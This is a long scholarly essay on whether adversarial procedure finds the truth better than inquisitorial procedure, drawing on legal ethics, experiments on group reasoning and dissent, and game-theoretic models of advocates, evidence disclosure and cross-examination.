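Langbein's *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985) argues that German courts gather facts in private lawsuits with less distortion than American courts, where each side prepares its own witnesses and hires its own experts. In a German civil case, as in a criminal one, the judge leads the questioning, and the lawyers have rarely gone over the testimony with the witnesses beforehand. The lawyers set out their clients' claims and name witnesses, but the judge decides whom to hear and in what order. The court normally chooses the expert, who has no side to please. Hearings are spread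 out over time, so the parties can answer a surprising fact at the next one, and the court need not hear the rest of the case if an early point settles it.

The arrangement also keeps the benefit of partisan effort without partisan control of the questioning, two things that the truth-finding defense treats as one. German civil litigants still have every reason to look for helpful evidence and tell the court about it. Fuller's worry remains, since the judge has to form a theory to decide which witness to hear first. Yet counsel can comment on the evidence as it comes in, propose more witnesses and argue for a different reading, all of which Fuller thought would keep the judge's mind open. His argument requires two opposed voices in the courtroom, but it doesn't obviously require that they ask most of the questions.

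A passive judge also does not remove the danger of forming a theory early. American detectives form theories too, and they decide which leads to follow before any defense lawyer arrives. The defense can test the detective's theory with its own investigation, if the defendant can afford one.

Ronald Allen and three co-authors disputed most of Langbein's claims in 1988, and the debate continued through several more articles. Langbein described incentives and procedures, but he had no evidence from disputes where the truth was known that German judges found it more often. Fuller and Randall had no such evidence either. The objections so far show that partisan clash is not obviously the best route to the truth, but it may still be as good as the alternatives.

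### Luban's fallback

Luban reaches roughly that position. He rejects the truth argument and the claims that the adversarial process is the best guardian of legal rights or good in itself. He defends the process only on pragmatic grounds. A society needs some way of deciding cases, the adversarial one "seems to do as good a job as any," and replacing it would be expensive and risky. By the same reasoning, Luban thinks Germany should keep its inquisitorial courts.

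The burden of change is the weakest part of this, at least as an argument against reform, because a country can adopt court-appointed experts or wider disclosure without replacing its whole system. Langbein (1997), in *Cultural Chauvinism in Comparative Law*, attacks the idea that American culture rules out borrowing from German procedure, and says such arguments hide real injustices. Frankel mentions a compromise made under much less favorable conditions, before the Nuremberg trials. The Soviet delegation complained that under American practice a defendant learned of the evidence against him too late to prepare. The Allies agreed on an indictment that revealed more than an American one and less than a Soviet or French one.

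Even if the pragmatic justification succeeds, it doesn't give lawyers the excuse they often want for acts that would be wrong if anyone else did them, such as humiliating an honest witness. If the adversarial process were clearly the best way to find the truth, a lawyer could argue that such acts serve a greater good. Her argument is much weaker if the process is merely no worse than the alternatives. Luban concludes that the system "can excuse only slight moral wrongs" (quoted in Spaulding 2008, *The Rule of Law in Action*), and that a lawyer should break a professional rule when it conflicts with a serious moral duty. Luban treats criminal defense as a special case because the advocate protects a person against the power of the state, but that reason is based on rights rather than on finding the truth.

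Spaulding retells a civil case in which Samuel Williston, a well-known scholar of contract law, defended a client in a financial dispute. The other side had never asked about certain letters. The court found for Williston's client, and the chief justice gave as one reason a supposed fact that Williston knew was false. The letter that disproved it was in front of him, but he said nothing. He later wrote that he had no doubt he had acted properly, though he was "somewhat uncomfortable at the time." The truth-finding defense can't excuse his silence, which left a false finding in the judgment. The pragmatic justification excuses it only if the harm to the plaintiff was slight.

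Spaulding objects that Luban's theory gives lawyers very little guidance. Luban sometimes writes as if any wrong that is more than slight defeats the excuse, and sometimes as if the opposing moral duty must be serious. He does not say whose view of seriousness counts. Lawyers seldom know all the facts, and a moral judgment they make halfway through a case may look foolish by the end. If they betrayed clients over modest wrongs, clients would stop consulting them about anything important. If only grave wrongs count, the theory changes less than it seems to, because American lawyers are already allowed to turn away clients they find objectionable and to withdraw when a client insists on something repugnant.

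These are good objections to Luban's test as a rule of conduct, but they do less to support the excuse. A lawyer who is unsure whether a letter would change the result has some reason to leave the matter to her opponent. Williston didn't have that reason, because he had heard the judge rely on the mistake.

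## Evidence that argument between people who disagree improves reasoning

Fuller, Frankel and Langbein argued mostly from incentives and courtroom experience. The truth-finding defense also rests on a more general claim, that people reason better when they have to answer someone who disagrees. Psychologists have tested this claim on problems with known answers.

### Mill's argument

John Stuart Mill gave the claim its best-known form in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that on most subjects the truth depends on weighing two sets of reasons, so a person who can't answer the opposing reasons has no ground for preferring his own opinion. His model was the lawyer Cicero, who studied his adversary's case at least as hard as his own. Mill thought people need to hear the other side from those "who actually believe" it and will do their utmost for it, not just from their own teachers' summaries. Where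 no real opponents exist, he wanted people to imagine them and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could invent.

Mill thought open discussion benefits "the calmer and more disinterested bystander," whose position is roughly that of a judge. He expected little improvement in the debaters, because discussion often hardens partisans, who reject a truth because an opponent stated it. He made an exception for mathematics, where he thought there was nothing to be said for the wrong side. Most experiments since then have used logic and mathematics, because psychologists can score the answers.

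### The argumentative theory of reasoning

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed an explanation for why argument should help. According to their argumentative theory, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. Someone who wants to convince a listener looks for reasons on her own side, and the listener, who might be misled, has to check them. If the theory is right, people will be biased when they produce arguments and more exacting when they judge someone else's.

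If this is right, one-sidedness can be useful. Several people can each build the best case for a different answer and then test each other's cases, which takes less effort than having each person examine every answer alone. Mercier and Sperber say this requires people who disagree "but have a common interest in the truth." Members of a group that already agrees only hear more reasons for their shared view and become surer of it.

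David McRaney describes a test of the difference between producing and judging arguments in *How Minds Change* (2022). Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others asked people to write down arguments for their answers to a series of questions, and later showed them some of their own arguments as if another person had written them. People examined these arguments more carefully than when they knew the arguments were their own.

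Other evidence is less favorable. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies that used almost identical methods and reached opposite results. Each side thought the study that contradicted its view was much more poorly conducted. Mercier and Sperber reply that these people already had an opinion, so they were producing counterarguments rather than evaluating the studies. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can reclassify any biased evaluation as producing arguments. And if they are right, we should expect careful evaluation mainly from listeners who have not yet taken a side.

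Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that people then came to use it to reflect and make decisions. The truth-finding defense requires only that arguing with an opponent leads to better answers, whatever reasoning evolved for.

### A card problem, alone and in groups

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the standard test in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards one must turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other." People tend to choose the E and the 4, the cards the rule mentions. The right answer is the E and the 7. A consonant behind the 4 would not break the rule, but a vowel behind the 7 would.

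About 9 percent of people solve the problem alone. When David Moshman and Molly Geil had people discuss it in small groups in 1998, about 75 percent got it right, according to Massolo and Traversi's *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025). Later experiments in Japan also found large improvements. In six studies, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do, and even specialists underestimated the benefit of discussion (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*).

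Psychologists call the usual explanation "truth wins", meaning that once one member understands the problem, she can convince the rest. Transcripts show that most people give up their first answer only after someone has thoroughly persuaded them that it was wrong. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the correct solution to a reasoning problem spread through large groups that could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when people could only show each other their answers.

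### Good arguments or confident speakers

A good argument can correct people's mistakes even without a confident speaker, which matters for courts because a practiced lawyer can sound certain of anything. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 42 students in Paris three short arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Each student then read a printed argument by an earlier participant, without phrases that signal confidence, such as "it's obvious." Students who had a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases, while none switched in the 35 cases where a student had the right answer and read an argument for a wrong one.

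Their next experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one argument for the right one. Those who had been more confident were just as likely to change. To check that the wording alone was not persuading people, Trouche and colleagues altered the puzzle so that the same argument was invalid. Only one person in 26 was persuaded by it.

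They also gave the original puzzle to 87 Swiss students, who worked alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 percent. Eleven groups had at least one member who had solved the puzzle alone, and all eleven adopted that member's answer, even though in four of them someone else had been the most confident. This count excludes a group that rejected the standard answer, arguing that a widow is neither married nor unmarried. Three more groups found the right answer even though every member had started out wrong.

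People can recognize the better argument regardless of the speaker's confidence, but they don't always do so. Trouche and colleagues' result is limited because they deliberately chose problems on which arguments were likely to matter most. In a further experiment with ten-year-olds, on a problem about a trader's profits, 13 groups had a member with the right answer, but that answer prevailed in only 8 of them, and the children's confidence predicted the outcome about as well as correctness did. In an older study of pairs working on easy mathematics, the more confident partner was wrong in twelve pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

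The newest replication found smaller gains. Massolo and Traversi asked 115 Argentine psychology students to judge whether eight factual arguments were logically valid. Individuals were right 71 percent of the time and groups 78 percent. With another 111 students and arguments about abortion, the figures were 67 and 77 percent. Massolo and Traversi conclude that "truth wins" describes the groups in the first study, while majority rule better describes those in the second. But in both studies, a member who alone had the right answer usually failed to persuade the group. The group adopted her answer 27 percent of the time on the factual arguments and in 7 of 17 cases on abortion. One reason may be that the students only had to answer yes or no, so some had guessed correctly and had no argument to offer. Discussion also made the students worse at spotting invalid arguments for conclusions about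 abortion that they opposed.

Researchers now use the card problem to compare people with AI systems. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) draws on 500 recorded human discussions of the problem. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups of language models often lost a correct answer that only a minority held, as the Argentine students did.

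### When each person holds part of the evidence

In a lawsuit each side knows things that the other does not, whereas in the card problem everyone sees the same four cards. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, studied a problem closer to a lawsuit. Groups of three students played an airline's hiring committee and chose among four pilots. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. In most groups, every member saw all the good points of the weaker candidates and all the bad points of the best one, while the rest of the facts were divided among the three. Almost nobody could identify the best pilot before the discussion.

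| Situation before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Divided facts, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Divided facts, members disagreed and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Divided facts, members disagreed and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped groups even when no member was right at first. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and they mentioned more of the facts. An earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985 had found no such benefit. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attributed this partly to the experiment's design, which did not reliably produce the intended disagreement.

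The top row of the table, which matters most for courts, shows that groups with all the facts always chose correctly. Groups without all the facts did worse, however much their members disagreed. Unlike many litigants, nobody in this experiment had a reason to hide a fact, because all three members wanted the best pilot and correct groups entered a raffle for music vouchers. The results are therefore at least as good evidence for Frankel's proposal to make lawyers disclose what they know as for having lawyers argue against each other.

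### Sincere dissenters and assigned ones

Mill preferred opponents who believe what they say. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether sincerity matters, and describes the work in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In her first experiment, groups of four people who all favored low compensation for a personal injury claim discussed it by computer, separated by partitions. The messages they received from the other members were scripted, and in some groups one supposed member argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, while others read the same arguments but knew the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

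Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the position they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who was known to disagree with the assigned position, and one who was known to agree with it. Participants who faced a sincere dissenter suggested more and better solutions to a management problem than those who faced any of the three, even the one who agreed with the position she was asked to argue. Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone they know is playing a role, partly because they know they can't change that person's mind. *Productive conflict in group decision making*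 (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, likewise found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favorite option.

Assigned dissent may still be useful despite these results. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews finding that devil's advocates and similar techniques improve group decisions. Nemeth also measured what people thought and how many solutions they produced, not whether they reached a correct answer, and an award for pain and suffering has no clearly correct amount.

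### What carries over to a trial

The better argument wins most reliably when someone can show that an answer is right, using ideas that everyone present understands. The participants also need access to the same facts, and they must be free to change their minds. Some questions at trial come close to this. If an expert has added up a company's losses wrongly, the other side's lawyer can point to the mistake and anyone can check it. Argument can't settle other questions, such as whether the friend in the tavern really saw past the pillar, the way it settles whether to turn over the 7.

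Lawyers also can't give in, as the losing members of the successful groups did. A lawyer who privately realizes during closing argument that her opponent is right must still argue for her client, so any correction has to come from the judge or juror. One of the control experiments by Trouche and colleagues resembles that situation. People answered the puzzle about Linda, then read one argument for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, without discussing either. The number who were right rose from 5 to 26 out of 55, and nobody switched from the right answer to the wrong one, but more than half were still wrong. In a discussion, they could have said which step they didn't follow. A judge can interrupt a lawyer to ask about such a step, but jurors usually have to listen without asking questions.

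Nemeth's findings count against Fuller's claim that opposing lawyers stop a judge from settling on an early theory. In her first experiment, an opponent assigned to disagree made people defend their early view more, and everyone in court knows that lawyers are hired to argue. The comparison is not exact, because her participants had already taken a position, whereas judges are supposed to wait until they have heard both sides. Lawyers also usually represent parties who do disagree, and they tend to come to believe in their client's case.

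The research supports having opposed parties who each look for evidence and criticize the other's arguments, because people are poor at finding flaws in their own. It does not show that the parties' lawyers should also control the questioning, so it is as consistent with the German civil courts Langbein describes as with American ones.

Jury deliberation resembles the experiments more closely than the contest between lawyers does. Jurors have heard the same evidence, disagree sincerely, normally have no stake in the result and are free to change their minds. But many verdicts depend on whom to believe, and on questions without a demonstrable answer the majority is likely to prevail whether or not it is right. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth stresses the power of a first-ballot majority and adds that a single dissenter,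 even a mistaken one, makes it easier for others to think for themselves. If all twelve jurors agree from the start, discussion will probably just make them more certain.

Jurors can correct each other's reasoning, but they can't supply a witness whom neither lawyer called. Deliberation also isn't unique to the adversarial process. In Germany, panels of professional and lay judges try serious crimes, and they too argue with each other before they decide.

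## What formal models say about competing advocates

Nobody in the hiring experiments had a reason to hide a fact, but litigants often do. Since the 1980s, economists have worked out what a judge can learn from people who want to win, using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people will do. Unlike Fuller and Frankel, the economists had to state every assumption, so readers can see which ones a conclusion depends on.

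### What a judge can infer from silence

Suppose a factory sues a supplier over a breakdown that closed it for anywhere from zero to ten days, all equally likely. The factory has a log of the closure, which it can withhold but not forge, and the judge knows the log exists. If she assumed the average of five days whenever she saw no log, a factory that had closed for six days or more would show its log. She would then infer from a missing log that the closure lasted zero to five days, or two and a half on average, so a factory that had closed for three days would show its log too. The same reasoning repeats until any factory that had closed at all would show its log.

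Let t be the true number of days and m the judge's estimate after silence. The factory discloses whenever t > m, so a correct estimate must satisfy m = E[t | t ≤ m], the average of t over the cases in which the factory stays silent. The only solution is m = 0.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition between parties may be unnecessary, because a judge who knows what evidence could exist and what each party wants can learn everything from one of them.

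An opponent is more useful to a judge who takes evidence at face value. If she saw no log, she would assume the factory had closed for five days. A factory that had closed for only two would therefore withhold the log, but a supplier with a copy would show it to her. Whenever her assumption is wrong, one side gains by correcting it. But if the supplier has no copy, she never finds out, and Milgrom and Roberts accordingly found that competition is not generally enough when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed. Competition between the parties thus helps most when jurors are bad at reasoning about missing evidence, but only if both sides have the evidence.

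Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, dropped the assumption that the parties always have evidence, so the judge cannot tell a factory that lost its log in a fire from one that is hiding it. He compared an adversarial procedure, in which the judge hears two parties who may lack evidence, with an inquisitorial one, in which she relies on her own investigation and is, on average, as well informed as the parties. He found the adversarial procedure strictly better.

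A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An employer and a worker disagree about whether the worker accepted a pay cut, and each is equally likely to be right. The employer has a 0.8 chance of holding proof of what happened, the worker has a 0.4 chance, and a neutral investigator has a 0.6 chance of finding it. The parties show proof only if it helps them.

- The investigator finds the answer 60 percent of the time and guesses correctly in half of the remaining cases, so she is right 80 percent of the time.
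- A judge who puts the burden of proof on the employer rules for the worker unless the employer proves its case. She is right in every case where the worker is right and in 80 percent of those where the employer is, or 90 percent overall.
- A judge who puts the burden on the worker is right only 70 percent of the time.

If q is the chance that the party with the burden holds proof, accuracy is (1 + q)/2. The two parties together have no more information than two investigators would, but the judge can put the burden on the party more likely to have proof and draw a conclusion from its silence. In this simplified version, the advantage disappears if both parties have a 0.6 chance of holding proof. Shin's model is richer, but he also attributes the advantage to placing the burden of proof well. In a 1996 working paper with the same title, Shin describes the advantage as increasing returns, because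 each improvement in a party's information is more valuable than the one before.

American criminal courts can make only limited use of this advantage. The defendant often knows better than anyone whether he committed the crime, but the jury is not allowed to treat his silence as evidence of guilt.

### One investigator or two advocates

Shin assumed that the parties already had their information. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked who would look for it, which bears on the claim that partisans search harder than a neutral official.

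Suppose two neighbors, Anna and Ben, claim the same strip of land. If evidence turns up for only one of them, an arbitrator gives that neighbor the strip. If evidence turns up for both or neither, she splits it. Searching for evidence for one side costs K and succeeds with probability x. The arbitrator has to pay people to search, but she can't write a contract that describes good evidence in advance, so their pay can depend only on her decision.

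Suppose each search costs 1 (K = 1) and has a 40 percent chance of success (x = 0.4), and a single investigator earns a reward whenever one neighbor gets the whole strip. If she searches only Anna's case, she has a 40 percent chance of the reward. If she searches both cases, she earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search adds only 8 percentage points because evidence for Ben often cancels evidence for Anna. To make that search worthwhile, the reward must be 1/0.08, or 12.5. Her expected pay is then 0.48 × 12.5 = 6, although the two searches cost 2.

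Now suppose each neighbor has an advocate who earns a reward only if that neighbor gets the whole strip. An advocate who does nothing cannot win. One who searches wins 24 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.6), so a reward of 1/0.24, or about 4.17, is enough to make searching worthwhile. Each advocate expects to earn 1, and their combined expected earnings of 2 just cover the cost of searching.

For any K and x, the investigator searches both cases rather than one if her reward w satisfies

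2x(1 − x)w − 2K ≥ xw − K,

which simplifies to w ≥ K/[x(1 − 2x)]. An advocate searches if x(1 − x)w ≥ K, or w ≥ K/[x(1 − x)]. With K = 1, the investigator's expected pay is about 2.7 at x = 0.2 and 11 at x = 0.45, while the advocates still cost 2 in total. At x = 0.5 the second search adds nothing to her chance of a reward, and above that it lowers the chance, so no reward will make her search both sides. Paying her for a split as well doesn't help, because she could then earn money by finding nothing.

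The advocates' advantage comes from tying pay to the decision. If the arbitrator could pay 2.5 for each piece of evidence, one investigator would search both cases for an expected total pay of 2, the same as the advocates. *Partisan Advocates* also considers pay that depends on the information provided, and still concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

A German judge's salary does not depend on who wins, so she doesn't face the investigator's problem in this form. The model better fits a detective whose superiors count solved cases, since evidence that clears his suspect undoes his earlier work. In an experiment on a similar conflict, *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (2011), people put effort into both tasks less often when one person had both.

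The example also assumes that searchers reveal everything they find. If the investigator can hide evidence, she earns the reward whenever at least one search succeeds, and a reward of 4.17 is enough to make her search both cases. But 16 percent of the time she finds evidence for both neighbors and throws one piece away, so one of them wrongly gets the whole strip. Advocates can cause a similar problem when one of them finds a document that helps the other side and hides it.

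*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank 2003) divides the search into two periods and shows that timing can also make advocates more expensive. If Anna's advocate finds evidence in the first period, Ben's advocate can achieve only a split, so she'll stop searching unless a split pays something. But then both advocates can earn money without finding anything. Suppose again that K = 1, and that a search succeeds with probability 0.4 in the first period and 1/3 in the second. Each advocate's expected pay must then be 3, while her searches cost 1.6 on average. If one advocate finishes before the other starts, the second one's reward can depend on what the first has found. This reduces the excess pay from 1.4 to 0.2 each, but the process takes twice as long.

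### Selected and exaggerated evidence

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb 2000) compares two ways of estimating a quantity. In the adversarial version, the judge relies on each side's most favorable piece of evidence, while in the inquisitorial version she averages a neutral sample. The parties have better information, but the neutral inquiry has no bias, and neither procedure is always better.

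Suppose garages quote anything from $1,000 to $2,000 for the same repair, with every amount equally likely. If each side collects 19 quotes and shows only the one that most helps its case, the plaintiff's will be about $1,950 and the defendant's about $1,050, and their midpoint is the true average of $1,500. When quotes are spread this evenly, the midpoint of the extremes is often more precise than an average of the same number of quotes, but it is less precise when most quotes cluster around the middle and a few are extreme.

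The midpoint's accuracy also depends on both sides searching equally hard. If the defendant can afford only three quotes, his lowest will be about $1,250 and the midpoint rises to $1,600. A judge who knew how many garages each side had called could correct for this, but lawyers don't normally disclose how many experts they tried before finding a helpful one.

Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, let the parties distort their evidence as well as select it. Both parties know the true damages. Testifying has a fixed cost, and distorting the evidence costs more the further a party moves from the truth, for example because experts charge more to support a larger distortion. Suppose the judge expects damages of $100,000 before hearing anyone, and testifying costs $3,000. If the true figure is between $97,000 and $103,000, nobody testifies and she awards $100,000.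 At $104,000 the plaintiff claims about $104,800, and at $110,000 he claims almost $111,000. The judge understands the plaintiff's incentives, subtracts the exaggeration and awards the right amount. If the true figure is below $97,000, the defendant testifies and understates the damages in the same way.

In this model, the two parties never testify in the same case, so the judge learns the truth without hearing them dispute each other's accounts. She hears one side's exaggerated account and corrects for the exaggeration.

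Emons and Fluet's inquisitorial judge gets her evidence from the parties, but she decides in advance whether to hear one, both or neither. This makes her closer to Langbein's German civil court than to Shin's independent investigator. She does better than the adversarial judge if accuracy matters very little, because she can save everyone the cost of testimony by hearing nobody. She also does better if accuracy matters a great deal, because she can require testimony even when the parties would have stayed silent. Between these extremes, the adversarial procedure can do better, because the parties know before she does whether the true figure is far enough from $100,000 to be worth arguing about.

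Other economists, such as Parisi (2002) in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, treat lawsuits as contests in which each side spends money to improve its chance of winning. The judge in these models does not reason about what the parties are hiding, so they are more useful for studying the cost of litigation than whether it uncovers the truth.

### Cross-examination with and without redirect

None of these models lets one side question the other. Fluet and Lanzi's model does, and the questioning tests whether a party has held something back. Suppose a plaintiff must prove that a builder damaged her wall, and each side is equally likely to be right. There is always an engineer's report, which is correct 70 percent of the time. In half of cases there is also a photograph that proves who is right. Both sides must spend money to find this evidence. A plaintiff who finds a helpful report and a photograph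 that hurts her case will show only the report. If the builder has not found the photograph himself, the judge cannot tell whether it exists.

The builder's lawyer now cross-examines the plaintiff, trying to make her look as if she is hiding something. Honest plaintiffs sometimes look that way under questioning, and plaintiffs who are hiding a photograph do so more often. Harsher questions make more plaintiffs look evasive, but if every plaintiff did, the judge would ignore it. The lawyer therefore makes his questions as harsh as he can while looking evasive is still just enough to tip the judge toward his client.

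At that point the judge thinks the plaintiff is equally likely to be right or wrong, so a ruling for the builder is no more likely to be correct than a ruling for her. The lawyer has replaced wrongful wins for plaintiffs with an equal number of wrongful losses. If both sides searched as hard as before, cross-examination would not change accuracy.

But they search less. The builder relies on questioning instead of looking for the photograph, and the plaintiff has less to gain from evidence that might not win the case. Fluet and Lanzi calculated an example with the probabilities above.

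| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Builder finds it | Honest plaintiff fails questioning | Concealing plaintiff fails | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

Redirect helps because the plaintiff's lawyer can ask the question that the builder's lawyer avoided. Harsh questions that mostly catch honest people no longer work, so the builder's lawyer has to choose questions whose results will survive redirect. Far fewer honest plaintiffs fail, but more of those who are hiding something get away with it.

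Even with redirect, cross-examination does not always improve decisions. When Fluet and Lanzi assumed questioning that more easily makes people look evasive, accuracy was 71.7 percent with cross-examination alone and 76.0 percent with redirect, both below the 76.8 percent without questioning. A judge with direct access to all the evidence would be right 85 percent of the time. The sizes of these differences depend on the numbers chosen for the example, but under the model's assumptions cross-examination alone always makes decisions worse.

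The model leaves out catching liars, one of the main uses of cross-examination. Its plaintiffs can hide evidence but can't invent it, and they answer questions truthfully. The model also doesn't show that lawyers need to ask the questions. Fluet and Lanzi prove that cross-examination followed by redirect gives the judge the same information as her own neutral questioning would, if she could ask the same questions. A German judge, who has the file, could come closer to asking them than Frankel's American judge.

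### What each result assumes

| Result | Forged evidence | Means of the two sides | The judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts: one party can be enough | Impossible | One party with the evidence is enough | Knows what evidence could exist and draws conclusions from silence |
| Shin: two parties beat an equally informed investigator | Impossible | Parties may lack evidence | Places the burden of proof well |
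| Dewatripont and Tirole: two advocates search for less pay | Impossible | Same cost and chance of success | Decides correctly on what she sees |
| Kobayashi and Froeb: neither procedure always wins | Parties select evidence | Unequal searching can skew the estimate | Follows a fixed rule |
| Emons and Fluet: the better procedure depends on costs | Possible, but bigger lies cost more | Same costs, and both know the truth | Corrects for exaggeration |
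| Fluet and Lanzi: cross-examination needs redirect | Impossible | Same search costs | Weighs the questioning correctly |

If forgery is free, Milgrom and Roberts's argument from silence fails, because every factory can produce a log showing ten days. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates have no reason to search if they can make up evidence for less than K, the cost of searching. If both advocates make up evidence, the arbitrator always sees conflicting documents and splits the land. Emons and Fluet's judge can correct for exaggeration only because exaggerating costs the parties money, so if lies were free, she could learn nothing from their claims.

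Shin's ranking can reverse even if lying is costly. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) revisits his comparison with parties who can misreport at a cost, and shows that the inquisitorial procedure is always better under some conditions. A judge who is likely to obtain precise information of her own can come close to knowing everything, while the parties' reports still leave her uncertain. She can't have this advantage in Shin's model, which ties her information to theirs. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when presenting genuine evidence is costly, parties may disclose less if others disclose more, and adding another party can leave the judge worse off.

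Unequal means weaken the case for advocates most. If Ben cannot afford one in the land dispute, the arbitrator decides differently in 40 of every 100 cases. Anna gets the whole strip in 16 cases that should have ended in a split, and the arbitrator splits it in 24 cases that Ben should have won. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial procedure always reaches a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But they also found that the inquisitorial procedure may still be better because the state controls all the spending on investigation, while a defendant's wealth limits what he can spend under the adversarial one. Their result also supports public funding of defense investigations, which could keep the lower cost without making the defense depend on private wealth.

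A judge who reasons well can partly make up for inequality between the parties. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, she has more reason to suspect the plaintiff of hiding a photograph if the builder was unlikely to have found it himself. A judge who overlooks this will trust the plaintiff too much. If the judge in the pay dispute puts the burden on the wrong party, her accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent, below the investigator's 80. The builder's lawyer limits how harshly he questions plaintiffs only because the judge would discount questioning that makes too many honest people look dishonest. If jurors don't discount it, he does best by making every plaintiff look dishonest.

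## Thibaut and Walker's experiments on gathering and judging evidence

The economists' results depend on how hard advocates search and how well judges allow for one-sided evidence. In the early 1970s, at the University of North Carolina, Thibaut and Walker studied how students behaved in both roles. According to Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), they concluded from these experiments that adversarial procedure is better than inquisitorial procedure at establishing facts and combating bias. They published that conclusion in 1975, but in their 1978 theory they recommended neutral inquiry wherever truth is the main aim.

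### Fifty statements from one presenter or two

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and a graduate student, Allan Lind, tested Fuller's claim that opposing lawyers keep a judge from making up her mind too early. College students acted as judges in a case about a tavern fight and had to decide whether one man's violent response to an assault was lawful. They all heard the same 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting that it was lawful and 25 that it was not. To make half of the students expect guilt, the experimenters read them other cases beforehand, most of which involved unlawful conduct.

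Some students then heard the statements from two people, who sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense" and each presented the facts that helped one side. Others heard all 50 statements from a single person, who also presented each side's facts separately. In both versions, the judges only listened.

The number of presenters made no significant difference to the verdicts of students who had no expectation of guilt. Students who expected guilt were significantly more likely to vote to convict after hearing one presenter than after hearing two. Damaska notes that this gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the incriminating statements.

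*Ordering Proof* (Spottswood 2015) summarizes the two explanations Thibaut and his colleagues gave. People tend to resist anyone who is openly trying to persuade them, and a contest between two sides may make judges more aware of their own bias. In a 1977 review of the team's book, *Procedural Justice*, the psychologist Shari Diamond and the law professor Hans Zeisel similarly suggested that judges expect a prosecutor to slant the case and discount what he says, but assume that a single presenter is balanced and so accept his statements less critically.

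The result is more favorable to Fuller's argument than Nemeth's experiments with devil's advocates are, but these students had only an expectation from other cases and had not taken a position on the case itself.

### Damaska's objections

Damaska accepted the results but denied that they had anything to do with finding the truth. The students received statements of fact and apparently had to assume they were true, so nobody had to work out whether a witness was lying or mistaken, which is the main purpose of cross-examination. The students had to infer what the man had believed, but they mostly had to judge whether the accepted facts made his use of force lawful. Damaska therefore thought the two presenters were closer to lawyers making closing arguments than to lawyers presenting evidence. German trials also end with opposed closing arguments, so if a second presenter does reduce bias,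 both kinds of court already have that benefit.

The verdicts also had no right answer, so students who convicted because they expected guilt may have applied the law correctly while those who resisted the expectation did not. Damaska compared the evenly divided case to Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equal haystacks and needs a push before it can move. An expectation that decides such a case might have no effect in an ordinary one. He also thought the difference might disappear if the experimenters told the students to convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

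Since the experimenters had created only an expectation of guilt, any procedure that weakened it would produce fewer convictions. That would change the mix of wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, but the total number of errors might rise or fall.

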